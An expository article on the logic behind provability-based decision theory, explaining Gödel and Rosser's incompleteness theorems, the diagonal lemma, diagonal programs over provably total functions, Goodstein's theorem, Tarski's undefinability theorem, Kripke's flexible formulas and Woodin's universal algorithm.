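# Diagonal definitions, consistency and self-obfuscation in provability-based decision theory

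## What can a formal theory say about its own proofs?

Provability-based decision theory studies agents that are computer programs and choose actions by proving sentences in a formal theory of arithmetic. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I do a, the outcome is u" and then takes the action with the best proven outcome. Because the agent is itself a program, its theory can also describe the agent's own action, and a proof about that action can ruin the comparison between alternatives. The usual remedy is a diagonal definition, a device from logic that makes an object differ from every item on a list, or from whatever a theory proves about it. An agent built this way ensures that its own theory cannot rule out any of its actions, which is called self-obfuscation.

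Defining an object to contradict whatever a theory proves about it might lead to a contradiction. Whether it does, and what the theory must fail to prove if it doesn't, depends on what the theory can prove about its own proofs. Kurt Gödel settled the main questions in 1931, and the agents' definitions use his methods almost unchanged.

### Proofs as numbers

A formal theory starts from a language. The language of arithmetic has the symbol 0, a symbol S for "plus one", symbols for addition, multiplication and "less than", and the logical symbols: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if, then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for every) and ∃ (there is). Every natural number has a name in this language, called its numeral. For example, the numeral for 2 is SS0. A theory is a set of sentences in the language, called its axioms. Its theorems are the sentences that follow from the axioms by the rules of logic.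 A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory is useless because it proves every sentence.

The theories that matter here are also computably axiomatised, meaning a machine can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom. Without that condition, one could declare every truth of arithmetic an axiom, and nobody could check a proof.

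Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a very small theory of this kind. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck 2022) sets it out in eight axioms, such as x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). Q proves every correct sum and product but very few general statements. For example, it proves 0 ≠ S0, S0 ≠ SS0 and so on for each number, but it does not prove that no number is its own successor. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory, adds induction: for each formula φ(x), if φ holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. This gives PA infinitely many axioms, but an algorithm can check whether a given formula is one of them. In what follows, T is any consistent, computably axiomatised theory with enough arithmetic to describe computations and proofs, and PA is the main example.

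T's language is about numbers, so we assign each sentence a number in order to refer to it in T. Heck's scheme treats the symbols as hexadecimal digits. The symbol 0 gets the digit b and = gets f, so the sentence 0 = 0 becomes bfb, which is 3,067 in decimal. No symbol gets the digit 0, so that digit can separate the sentences of a proof, and the whole proof can be written as a single number. Any other scheme would also work if a machine could convert sentences to numbers and back.

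A machine can decide whether a number y codes a proof in T of the sentence that x codes. It decodes y into lines, checks that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and compares the last line with x. This procedure always halts with a yes or a no. Although Q is weak, for every relation that a machine can decide, there is a formula whose correct instances Q proves and whose incorrect instances Q refutes. Let Prf(y, x) be such a formula for the proof relation of T, and let ⌜φ⌝ be the numeral of φ's code. If the number p codes a proof of φ in T, then T proves Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝), and if it does not, T proves ¬Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝).

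"T proves φ" then becomes the arithmetical sentence ∃y Prf(y, ⌜φ⌝), usually shortened to □φ. It is a sentence about the natural numbers, like a sentence about primes.

### Searches that succeed and searches that never do

The sentence □φ means that a certain search succeeds. The search goes through 0, 1, 2 and so on, checks each number with a procedure that always halts, and stops at the first one that passes. Logicians call sentences of this form Σ1. Strictly, a Σ1 sentence begins with "there is", followed by a condition in which every quantifier has an upper bound, so a finite calculation settles the condition for any given number.

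Even Q proves every true Σ1 sentence. This property is called Σ1-completeness. If a Σ1 sentence is true, some particular number n passes the check it describes. That check is a finite calculation, so T can reproduce it line by line to prove that n passes, and therefore that some number passes. Similarly, if a program halts with output 5, the record of its run is finite, so T proves that it halts with output 5. Since □φ is itself a Σ1 sentence, whenever T proves φ, T also proves □φ.

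There is no such guarantee for the claim that a search never succeeds. If the claim is true, T can prove for each number that it fails the check, but a proof is finite and cannot go through all the numbers one by one. It needs a general reason why they all fail, and the axioms may not supply one. Q, for example, cannot prove that no number is its own successor. Adding induction makes this provable, but Gödel showed that adding axioms never resolves all such cases.

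### The diagonal lemma and Gödel's sentence

Gödel needed a sentence that refers to its own code. The diagonal lemma guarantees that for every formula A(x) with one free variable, there is such a sentence D, for which T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The trick is to feed a formula its own name. Heck's warm-up example in English takes the phrase "frogs eat x" and puts the phrase, in quotation marks, in the place of its own x. The result is the sentence: frogs eat "frogs eat x". (They don't.) In arithmetic, let d(n) be the number one gets by taking the formula with code n, writing the numeral for n in place of its free variable, and coding the result. A machine can compute d. Suppose for a moment that the language has a symbol for it. Then, given A(x):

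1. Let B(x) be the formula A(d(x)), and let k be its code.
2. Let D be B(k), which is the sentence A(d(k)).
3. By the definition of d, d(k) is the code of what B(x) becomes when the numeral for k replaces x. What it becomes is D. So d(k) = ⌜D⌝, and T can verify this by calculation.
4. Putting equals for equals in A(d(k)), T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The language of arithmetic has no symbol for d, so the proof needs a small repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* provides. Since d is computable, some formula S(x, x, y) expresses "y is d(x)", and we can define B(x) as ∃y[A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)]. The rest of the proof goes through as before. Halbach (2025), in *Diagonalization and the Paradoxes*, avoids the repair by working in a theory of strings with built-in quotation and substitution, where the core of the proof takes three lines. Halbach notes that this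 shortcut is not available for Gödel's theorems, because Gödel first had to show that plain arithmetic can define these operations. Heck recounts a story from the logician George Boolos about a graduate student who needed about six pages to write out the corresponding formula in primitive notation.

The lemma gives a provable equivalence between D and A(⌜D⌝), so the two are either both true or both false. It establishes nothing about what D means, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* rightly warns against relying on the common gloss that D "says of itself" that it has the property A. The equivalence is enough for everything that follows. The construction also works for several formulas at once, giving sentences D and E that are each equivalent to a statement about the other's code. This is the version to use when a program and its surroundings refer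 to each other.

Apply the lemma to the formula "x is not provable in T". The result is Gödel's sentence G, for which T proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose T proves G. Then T proves □G, by Σ1-completeness, and ¬□G, because it proves G ↔ ¬□G, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to its own unprovability, G is true.

Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. Then, by the equivalence, T proves □G, the claim that the search for a proof of G succeeds. If T is consistent, there is no such proof, so T has proved a false Σ1 sentence. Consistency alone does not rule this out. A theory that proves no false Σ1 sentence is called Σ1-sound, so a Σ1-sound T proves neither G nor ¬G.

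J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. He replaced "there is a proof of x" with "there is a proof of x, and no smaller number codes a proof of the negation of x". The diagonal lemma, used with this formula, gives a sentence that is undecided in every consistent T. With Rosser's improvement, the first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent, computably axiomatised theory containing Q leaves some sentence of its language neither proved nor refuted.

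"Unprovable" here means unprovable in a particular theory. Adding G to T as an axiom gives a theory that proves G in one line but has a new Gödel sentence.

### Why a consistent theory cannot prove its consistency

Let ⊥ be some plainly refutable sentence, such as 0 = 1. The statement that T is consistent, Con(T), is then ¬□⊥: the search for a proof of 0 = 1 never succeeds. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T does not prove Con(T). (T needs somewhat more than Q for the standard proof. PA has plenty.)

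The idea is that T can carry out the first half of the argument about G. That half went: if T is consistent, T does not prove G. It used nothing beyond elementary facts about finite lists of sentences. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, reduces those facts to three conditions:

- if T proves φ, then T proves □φ;
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ);
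- T proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition is already familiar. The second holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ. The third is the first condition proved inside T. Its proof is the laborious one, and for PA the details take about a dozen pages.

We now reason inside T and assume □G. The third condition gives □□G. T also proves G → ¬□G, so the first two conditions give □G → □¬□G, and hence □¬□G. Both □G and its negation are then provable, and so is ⊥. T therefore proves □G → □⊥, whose contrapositive is Con(T) → ¬□G. Since T proves that ¬□G is equivalent to G, it also proves Con(T) → G. If T proved Con(T), it would then prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

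Heck draws a corollary that is in some ways more useful than the theorem: T does not prove ¬□φ for any sentence φ, although there are many sentences that T does not prove. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that even one sentence lacks a proof is also a proof of consistency. Likewise, an agent that reasons in T may never find a proof that it takes some action, but it cannot prove in T that no such proof exists.

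Nor does T prove □φ → φ, "if φ is provable then φ", as a general principle. For φ = ⊥ that principle just is Con(T). (By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ outright.)

None of this is a reason to doubt PA. Its axioms are true of the natural numbers, so it is consistent, and set theory proves this. The second theorem, unlike the first, depends on how one expresses provability. If one builds the consistency statement from Rosser's formula instead of Prf, even Q proves it, although the two formulas pick out the same proofs when the theory is consistent. For this reason, □ always stands for ordinary provability, defined with Prf.

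### Consistent, Σ1-sound, sound

A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. PA is sound, so we can trust everything it proves. Σ1-soundness is a weaker property. When a Σ1-sound theory proves that a search succeeds, the search does succeed, but the theory may still prove a false statement of a more complicated form, such as "there is an x such that for every y" followed by a checkable condition. Consistency, the weakest of the three properties, only rules out contradictions, so a consistent theory can still prove many false statements.

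The standard example is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is inconsistent. The extra axiom is false, but the theory is consistent. If adding ¬Con(PA) to PA led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The theory proves that a search for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 succeeds. The search never succeeds, so the theory is not Σ1-sound. It also proves its own inconsistency, since any proof from the axioms of PA is also a proof from a larger set of axioms. For each particular number n, it proves by calculation that n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1. This is consistent with its theorem that some number codes such a proof, because a contradiction would need a single proof that no number does.

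If a consistent theory T proves that a search never succeeds, then the search never succeeds. If it did succeed, T would also prove that it succeeds, by Σ1-completeness, and would therefore be inconsistent. For the same reason, any program that T proves runs forever does run forever. But consistency alone doesn't prevent T from proving that a program halts when it actually runs forever.

### Models with extra numbers

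Models give another way to see the same facts. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with a meaning for 0, S, + and the other symbols, that makes all the theory's axioms true. The natural numbers with the usual operations are the standard model of PA. Heck's non-standard model of Q consists of the natural numbers and one additional object, for which Heck chooses Augustus Caesar. Caesar is his own successor, and any sum that includes Caesar equals Caesar. With suitable definitions of multiplication and "less than", all eight axioms of Q hold in this model, but "no number is its own successor" is false, so Q cannot prove it.

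Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, which is different from his incompleteness theorems, establishes that T proves φ if and only if φ is true in every model of T. So if T does not refute φ, meaning that T does not prove ¬φ, then ¬φ is false in some model of T, and φ is true in that model.

PA does not refute ¬Con(PA), so PA has a model in which ¬Con(PA) is true. In this model, then, some object c satisfies the formula Prf(c, ⌜0 = 1⌝). What is c? It is none of 0, 1, 2 and so on, since PA proves of each of them that it fails the formula, and whatever PA proves is true in the model. PA also proves, for each n, that everything below n is one of 0, 1, …, n − 1, and that any two numbers are either equal or one is below the other. So c lies above all the ordinary numbers. The model contains the natural numbers as an initial stretch and further objects beyond them, and c is one of those. (Caesar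 has no place in it, since PA proves by induction that nothing is its own successor.)

People say that PA "is inconsistent" in the model, with quotation marks because no list of sentences that anyone could write down or check leads from the axioms of PA to 0 = 1. The object c satisfies a formula that, among the ordinary numbers, holds only of codes of proofs. Beyond the ordinary numbers, the formula no longer picks out real proofs, and no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the ordinary numbers in the model. The model satisfies all the axioms of PA and contains no contradiction.

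The same thing happens with programs. Take a program that searches for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 and prints 1 if it finds one. In reality it runs forever, but PA cannot prove this, since that would amount to proving Con(PA). In the model with c, the sentence "the program halts and prints 1" is true, and the number of steps it takes to halt is one of the extra numbers. Models of PA can differ on a program's output only if the program really runs forever, because PA proves the output of any program that halts.

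## How can a theory define a function that differs from every function it knows, and stay consistent?

A program that searches PA for a contradiction runs forever, and PA cannot prove that it does. Some programs also halt on every input although T cannot prove that they do. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument produces one of them from T's theorems.

### A program that disagrees with a list

A program is total if it halts on every input. The sentence "program e is total" has the form "for every x there is a number s for which e halts on x within s steps", which has one more quantifier than a Σ1 sentence. T proves this sentence for many programs, and logicians call those programs provably total in T.

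Which programs these are depends on T. If one restricts PA's induction axioms to Σ1 formulas, the functions with provably total programs are exactly the primitive recursive ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of iterations is set before the loop starts. Full PA proves the totality of more functions, such as the Ackermann function, which is not primitive recursive, as Calude (2009) notes in *Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines*.

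A machine can list the programs that T proves total. It goes through 0, 1, 2 and so on, checking whether each number codes a proof in T. Whenever a proof's last line is "program e is total", it adds e to the list. Let f_0, f_1, f_2, … be the programs in the order they are listed. The list never ends, because for each number c, T proves that the program "print c and stop" is total. *On the existence of certain total recursive functions in nontrivial axiom systems* (da Costa and Doria, 1998) compiles such a list in the same way for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and allows repetitions, which do no harm.

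Now define

d(n) = f_n(n) + 1.

This is also a program. On input n, it runs the search until it has found f_n, runs f_n on n, and adds 1 to the output. Suppose the list began with five simple programs (a real list would begin with whatever the coding of proofs happened to put first):

| Program | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_0(x) = 7 | **7** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
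| f_1(x) = x + 3 | 3 | **4** | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| f_2(x) = x² | 0 | 1 | **4** | 9 | 16 |
| f_3(x) = 2^x | 1 | 2 | 4 | **8** | 16 |
| f_4(x) = number of primes up to x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **2** |
| d(x) | 8 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 3 |

The last row adds 1 to each number on the diagonal, so d differs from f_0 at 0, from f_1 at 1, and so on down the list.

### What happens at d's own place

But d is a program too. If it is on the list, it is f_k for some k, and then

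d(k) = f_k(k) + 1 = d(k) + 1.

No number equals itself plus one, so something in the argument must be wrong. The claim that d is a program is correct, because every step of its computation is mechanical.

On input k, d searches for f_k and finds its own code. It then runs d on k, which repeats the same steps. The computation never returns, so the number d(k) in the equation does not exist. In ordinary mathematics that would already remove the contradiction, though it means d is not total.

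T, however, would be inconsistent if d were on the list. If d is f_k, it is on the list because T proves that d is total, so T proves that d halts on k. T also proves, by a finite calculation, that the program at place k is d. T can then prove that if d halted on k, its output would be one greater than itself, and therefore that d does not halt on k.

So the false premise is that d is on the list. If T is consistent, it does not prove that d is total, and therefore the index k does not exist. The argument assumes only that T is consistent.

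### Does d always halt?

The function d is total if T is Σ1-sound, meaning that every search T proves to succeed really succeeds. For any n, T proves that f_n is total, and so proves that f_n halts on n. "f_n halts on n" is a Σ1 sentence, so it is true, and d(n) exists. For such a T, then, "d is total" is true but T does not prove it.

To see how much T is missing, we can try to carry out this argument in a formal theory. That requires an arithmetical sentence expressing that T is Σ1-sound. The textbook *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) supplies what is needed: a Σ1 sentence is true exactly when Robinson arithmetic, Q, proves it. We can thus express the Σ1-soundness of T as "Q proves every Σ1 sentence that T proves". Add this sentence to T as an axiom, and the new theory can reason as follows:

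1. Take any n. The list never ends, so it has a program f_n, together with a T-proof that f_n is total.
2. One more line turns this into a T-proof that f_n halts on n.
3. "f_n halts on n" is a Σ1 sentence and T is Σ1-sound, so f_n does halt on n.
4. Hence d halts on n, and since n was arbitrary, d is total.

T can carry out the first two steps without the new axiom. It proves, as a single general statement, that for every n there is a T-proof that d halts on n. But it cannot take the third step, from "there is a T-proof" to "it is true", so it does not prove that d halts on every n.

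It follows that a consistent T does not prove its own Σ1-soundness, since it would then prove that d is total. Conversely, if d is total, then T is Σ1-sound. To see this, suppose T proves a Σ1 sentence φ. Then T proves that the program that ignores its input and carries out the search φ describes is total, so this program is f_n for some n. If d halts on n, the search succeeds and φ is true. This argument is elementary enough for T to carry out, so T proves that the totality of d is equivalent to T's Σ1-soundness.

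The stronger theory has its own list, which includes d, and its own diagonal program, which it cannot prove total. The Ackermann function is a similar example for a weaker theory. *Unprovability results involving braids* (2007) presents it as the diagonal Ack(x) = Ack_x(x) of a sequence of primitive recursive functions. PA with induction restricted to Σ1 formulas proves that each function in the sequence is total, but it cannot prove that the diagonal is total. Full PA can.

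### Why consistency is not enough

Suppose T is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but has a false axiom. Take the program that ignores its input, searches for a PA-proof of 0 = 1, and prints 1 if it finds one. The axiom ¬Con(PA) implies that the search succeeds, so T proves that the program is total, which puts it on the list.

In the invented example, let it be the next program, f_5. Then d(0), …, d(4) are as before, but on input 5, d starts a search that never ends. T still proves that d(5) = 2, because it proves that f_5 prints 1. No computation refutes this, because the run never finishes.

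So for a theory that is consistent but not Σ1-sound, d differs from every program on the list that really is total, but d itself is not total. (This T even proves that d is not total. That happens to be correct, although the proof depends on the false axiom.)

### A function with a value everywhere

We can repair the definition so that T proves that there is always a value. Let

D(n) = f_n(n) + 1 if that computation halts, and 0 otherwise.

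T proves that D has exactly one value for every n, because the computation either halts or does not, and a program that halts has only one output. This proof does not depend on whether any particular program halts.

T also proves D(0) ≥ 1, D(1) ≥ 1, D(2) ≥ 1 and so on, one at a time. For a given n, the proof identifies f_n by calculation, includes T's proof that f_n is total, and concludes that the first case of the definition applies. But the general statement "D(n) ≥ 1 for every n" is the statement that d is total, so a consistent T does not prove it.

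T's proof that D has a value everywhere does not put D on the list and bring the contradiction back, because the list contains programs and D's definition is not a program. A machine following the definition would have to establish that a computation runs forever before it could print 0, and it cannot do so by waiting. Logicians therefore require a Σ1 definition, one that describes a successful search, when they call a function provably total. Cheng (2024), in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness*, calls a function provably total in T if T proves, for some Σ1 definition of the function, that there is always exactly one value.

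The word "some" matters because the same function can have several definitions, and T may prove more about one than about another. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives a simple way to reduce what T can prove about a function, by adding to the definition "the output on x is y" the condition that a search up to x finds no contradiction in T. If T is consistent, this condition always holds and the function's values stay the same, but T can no longer prove that every x has an output.

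When T is Σ1-sound, every computation f_n(n) halts, so the second case of D's definition never applies, and D and d are the same function. T can prove that this function has a value at every n when it is defined as D, but not when it is defined as d.

A Σ1-sound T still proves every value of d by reproducing the computation. In the example, it proves d(0) = 8, d(1) = 5 and d(3) = 9. For each n, it also proves that d differs from f_n, since d(n) = f_n(n) + 1. But it does not prove the single statement that all the computations halt. Smith (2011), in *The First Incompleteness Theorem*, calls a theory ω-incomplete when it proves every numerical instance of a statement but not the generalisation, and describes this as a sad shortcoming.

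Since T does not prove that D(n) ≥ 1 for every n, one can consistently add the axiom that D(n) = 0 for some n. Da Costa and Doria similarly conclude that if ZFC is Σ1-sound, one can consistently add to it the statement that a diagonal function of theirs is not total. Like PA + ¬Con(PA), the enlarged theory proves that an exception exists, but also proves of each particular number that it is not the exception. Smith calls this combination ω-inconsistency and considers it an outright disaster for a theory that is supposed to be about the natural numbers.

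### Goodstein's function

PA also cannot prove that some less contrived programs halt on every input, even though they do. One example comes from a sequence that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944, whose definition, unlike d's, does not refer to PA's proofs.

Any positive integer can be written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents, and their exponents, written the same way until no number larger than 2 appears. For example, 4 = 2^2. Replacing every 2 by 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3^3 − 1 = 26. The same notation in base 3 gives 26 = 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2, and replacing every 3 by 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next step goes from base 4 to base 5, and so on, and the sequence stops if it reaches 0.

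Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it continues 60, 83, 109 and climbs for an extremely long time before reaching 0 after more than 10^121,210,694 steps. Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. The usual proof replaces the base in each term with ω, the first infinite ordinal (ordinals continue the counting order beyond the natural numbers). Changing the base then leaves the ordinal the same, while subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the original sequence must reach 0.

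Goodstein's function gives the length of the Goodstein sequence from each starting number. An obvious program computes it by generating the sequence, counting the terms and stopping at 0. Goodstein's theorem is the statement that this program is total. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove the theorem. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) recounts that Goodstein had earlier deleted an explicit claim of unprovability from his paper after the logician Paul Bernays refereed it.

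The reason PA cannot prove Goodstein's function total looks different from the reason for d. Cheng describes the general method, which compares rates of growth. There is a hierarchy of faster and faster functions such that every function PA proves total eventually falls behind one of them. Goodstein's function outgrows the whole hierarchy, so PA cannot prove it total. But d only has to differ from each listed program at one input, so it need not even increase. In the table, it falls from 9 to 3.

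In both cases, though, PA proves each instance but not the general statement. For each starting number, "the sequence reaches 0" is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it, but PA does not prove that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. For a start of 4, a proof that wrote out every term would be absurdly long, but induction gives much shorter ones.

PA proves that Goodstein's program is total if and only if its own diagonal program is, though it proves neither total. Cheng observes that PA proves Goodstein's theorem, and the other well-known combinatorial statements that PA cannot prove, equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of PA. PA also proves that its Σ1-soundness is equivalent to the totality of d. Cheng adds that some artificially constructed unprovable statements of this general kind are not equivalent to Σ1-soundness.

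### Why truth leaves no escape

The diagonal program d avoids contradiction because a program can be total without T proving that it is. If the definition of d used "it is true that" in place of "T proves", d could not avoid contradiction this way.

Suppose a formula Tr(x) in the language of arithmetic held of exactly the codes of true sentences. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬Tr(x), gives a sentence L such that

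L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝)

is true. But if Tr defines truth, then L ↔ Tr(⌜L⌝) is true as well, and the two equivalences contradict each other. The argument makes no assumption about what any theory can prove, so there is nothing to give up except Tr. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem: no formula of arithmetic defines truth for the whole language of arithmetic.

The same failure appears with functions. If Tr existed, we could use it to pick out every formula that really defines a function with one value for each number. List these functions as h_0, h_1, h_2, … and let e(n) = h_n(n) + 1. Tr would also let us write e's definition as a formula. Since every h_n(n) exists, e has a value for every number, so its formula is on the list, say at place k. Then e(k) = e(k) + 1, which is impossible because e(k) is a number. A "0 otherwise" clause like the one in D would not help, because every h_n(n) already has a value.

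The trouble comes from combining truth with the whole language, and restricting either avoids it. If we list all the programs that are total, whether or not T proves it, the diagonal function has a value everywhere, but no program computes it, so it is not on the list. Defining truth for Σ1 sentences alone also avoids the trouble. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* notes that a Σ1 formula defines this truth, but its negation is not Σ1, so the sentence L built from that negation is not one of the sentences the formula has to be right about. We can also define truth for all of arithmetic in a richer language, such as that of set theory.

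Smith takes Tarski's theorem to be the underlying reason for incompleteness. A formula of arithmetic defines provability in PA, but no formula of arithmetic defines truth, so provability and truth must differ. If PA is sound, it must therefore fail to prove some truths. Smith quotes a letter in which Gödel gave the same explanation of his own result.

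## How little can a theory know about an object it defines?

A Σ1-sound T still proves each separate value of the diagonal function d. But another diagonal definition gives a program for which T cannot rule out any output.

### A program that outputs what T rules out

Let e be the program that searches T's proofs in order until it finds one whose last line is "e does not output a" for some number a, then outputs that a and stops.

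The definition can mention e without being circular because Kleene's recursion theorem, the diagonal lemma's counterpart for programs, guarantees that a program can use its own code as data. The sentence "e outputs a" is then an ordinary Σ1 sentence.

Suppose T is consistent. Two facts follow:

1. The program e never halts. If it halted with output a, T would prove "e outputs a". But e outputs a only after finding a T-proof of "e does not output a", so T would be inconsistent.
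2. For every number a, the theory T + "e outputs a" is consistent. If it were not, T would prove "e does not output a". The search would eventually reach that proof, or an earlier one of the same kind, and e would halt, contrary to the first fact.

So the sentences "e does not output 0", "e does not output 1" and so on are all true, but T proves none of them.

T does not prove "e outputs a" for any a either. If it proved "e outputs 7", it would also prove "e does not output 8", since a program has at most one output, and the second fact rules out such a proof. Consistency is enough here because a false theorem "e outputs 7" would immediately yield a refutation of every other output, and e halts when it finds one. By contrast, a consistent T may prove the false Σ1 sentence ¬G, the negation of Gödel's sentence. So every consistent T leaves "e outputs 7" undecided, which gives another proof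 of Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem.

### What T + Con(T) proves about e

T can carry out the proof of the first fact itself. Reason inside T and suppose that e outputs a. Then there is a T-proof of "e does not output a". By Σ1-completeness, which T also proves, there is a T-proof of "e outputs a" as well, so T is inconsistent. Conversely, if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including "e does not output 0", so e halts. T therefore proves

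e never halts ↔ Con(T).

It follows that T + Con(T) proves that e never halts, and refutes "e outputs a" for every a. So e's behaviour is undecided only relative to the base theory T, and one additional axiom, true whenever T is consistent, settles it completely. (If T + Con(T) is consistent, it has a program of its own, which searches the proofs of the stronger theory, and it cannot rule out any output of that program.)

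The program that prints 1 if it finds a T-proof of 0 = 1 halts in the same models of T as e, namely those in which Con(T) is false. But T proves that this simpler program never prints 2, whereas T does not rule out any output of e.

In a model where Con(T) is false, each sentence "e does not output a" has a "proof" with a non-standard code. The program e outputs the a whose "proof" has the smallest code, and this a varies from model to model. By the second fact, for every ordinary number a, there is a model in which e outputs a.

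The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is an extreme case. It proves its own inconsistency, and therefore that its program e halts, but it neither proves nor refutes any claim that e returns a particular output.

### Independent and flexible formulas

Since T excludes no output of e, we can let the output encode something more complicated than a number. This gives two kinds of formulas that Andrzej Mostowski and Saul Kripke introduced in the early 1960s.

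Mostowski's formulas are independent over T. A formula ξ(x) is independent over T if, however we choose between ξ(n) and ¬ξ(n) for each number n, T is consistent with all the chosen sentences together. This is stronger than requiring that T leave each ξ(n) undecided. For example, T leaves both "e outputs 0" and "e outputs 1" undecided, but it refutes their conjunction.

To get an independent formula, let ξ(x) be "e outputs a number whose binary expansion has a 1 in place x", counting from 0 at the right. Suppose we want ξ(0), ¬ξ(1) and ξ(2). The number 5 is 101 in binary, so T + "e outputs 5" proves all three, and this theory is consistent. The same method works for any finite pattern. An infinite pattern adds infinitely many axioms, but a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, so the infinite pattern is also consistent with T. This holds even for patterns that no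 program can compute.

Kripke's notion fixes the formula for all x at once, including the extra numbers of a non-standard model. Let Γ be a class of formulas. A formula γ(x) is flexible for Γ over T if, for every δ(x) in Γ, the theory

T + ∀x(γ(x) ↔ δ(x))

is consistent. Blanck (2018), in *Hierarchical incompleteness results for arithmetically definable fragments of arithmetic*, constructs such formulas from a program like e. In the simplest case, the theorem is that every consistent T has a Σ1 formula that is flexible for all Σ1 formulas. The proof goes as follows:

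1. Truth for Σ1 formulas is definable. Let Sat(z, x) be a Σ1 formula expressing "z codes a Σ1 formula that is true of x". For each Σ1 formula δ(x), T proves that Sat(⌜δ⌝, x) is equivalent to δ(x).
2. Let γ(x) be the formula "e outputs some number z, and Sat(z, x)". This is a Σ1 formula.
3. Take any Σ1 formula δ(x), and let k be its code. The theory T + "e outputs k" is consistent.
4. This theory proves that k is e's only output. It therefore proves that γ(x) is equivalent to Sat(k, x), and so to δ(x), for every x. Hence T + ∀x(γ(x) ↔ δ(x)) is consistent.

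So T cannot refute any of the claims that γ holds of exactly the primes, of exactly the even numbers, of every number, or of no number.

There are also definitions of truth for Σn formulas, which have n alternating blocks of quantifiers beginning with "there is". Replacing Sat with one of these definitions gives the general form of Kripke's theorem in *Varieties of truth definitions* (Gruza and Łełyk, 2023): for every n, some Σn formula is flexible for all Σn formulas.

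No formula γ is flexible for a class that contains ¬γ, because the axiom ∀x(γ(x) ↔ ¬γ(x)) is contradictory. In particular, no Σ1 formula is flexible for the class of Π1 formulas, which are the negations of Σ1 formulas. A Π1 sentence states that a certain search never succeeds.

### Woodin's universal algorithm

In any one model, e outputs at most one number, and no larger model can change that number. In 2011 W. Hugh Woodin published a program, now known as the universal algorithm, that doesn't have this restriction. It prints a list of numbers, and one can continue the list in any way by moving to a suitable larger model.

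The larger model must be an end-extension, meaning it contains the old model and all its new numbers lie above the old ones. A computation that halts in the old model takes the same steps in the new one, so numbers already on the list stay there.

Hamkins (2018), in *The Modal Logic of Arithmetic Potentialism and the Universal Algorithm*, gives a simplified proof for any consistent, computably axiomatised T that contains PA. The program has these properties:

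- PA proves that the list is finite.
- In the standard model, the list is empty.
- If the list is s in some model M of T, and t is any finite sequence in M that begins with s, then M has an end-extension that is also a model of T and in which the list is exactly t.

The second clause originally assumed that T is true of the natural numbers, but Hamkins (2022), in *Every Countable Model of Arithmetic or Set Theory Has a Pointwise-Definable End*, points out that T only needs to be consistent. When T is true of the natural numbers, as PA is, the third clause applies to the standard model, where the program's list is empty. So every finite sequence of natural numbers is the program's complete list in some model of PA.

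The simplest version of the program lists one number at a time. It uses a fixed ordering of T's axioms. At stage n, the program looks for a number a and a proof of "the program does not list a at stage n as its last number". The proof may use only the first k_n axioms, and k_n must be smaller at each stage than at the one before. When the program finds such a proof, it lists a and goes on to the next stage. Since k_n keeps decreasing, only finitely many stages can succeed, and PA can prove this.

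The logician Albert Visser compared the construction to an older argument about an exile who may enter a country only after proving that he will eventually leave it. Volodya Shavrukov independently found essentially the same proof in 2012 and circulated it under the slogan "On risks of accruing assets against increasingly better advice."

The proof that the list is empty in the standard model uses a theorem of Mostowski's. The theorem implies that in a model of T, a proof from the first k axioms, for an ordinary number k, cannot establish any ordinary sentence that is false in the model. Suppose the program lists something in a model M of T, and let n be the last successful stage. Then M contains a proof from the first k_n axioms that the number listed at stage n is not the last. But it is the last, so k_n cannot be an ordinary number. The earlier limits are larger, so none of them is ordinary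 either. If a stage succeeded in the standard model, its limit would be an ordinary number, and the same finite computation would succeed with the same limit in every model of T. T has a model because it is consistent, so this contradicts the result that no successful stage in a model of T has an ordinary limit.

To extend the list, take a model M in which the list is s. If M is the standard model, replace it with a non-standard end-extension in which the same sentences are true. Let n be the first stage that fails. Choose any number a in M, and choose a k larger than every standard number but smaller than all the earlier limits. Because stage n failed, M contains no proof from the first k axioms that refutes the statement that a is listed at stage n and is the last number. In M, then, those axioms are consistent with that statement.

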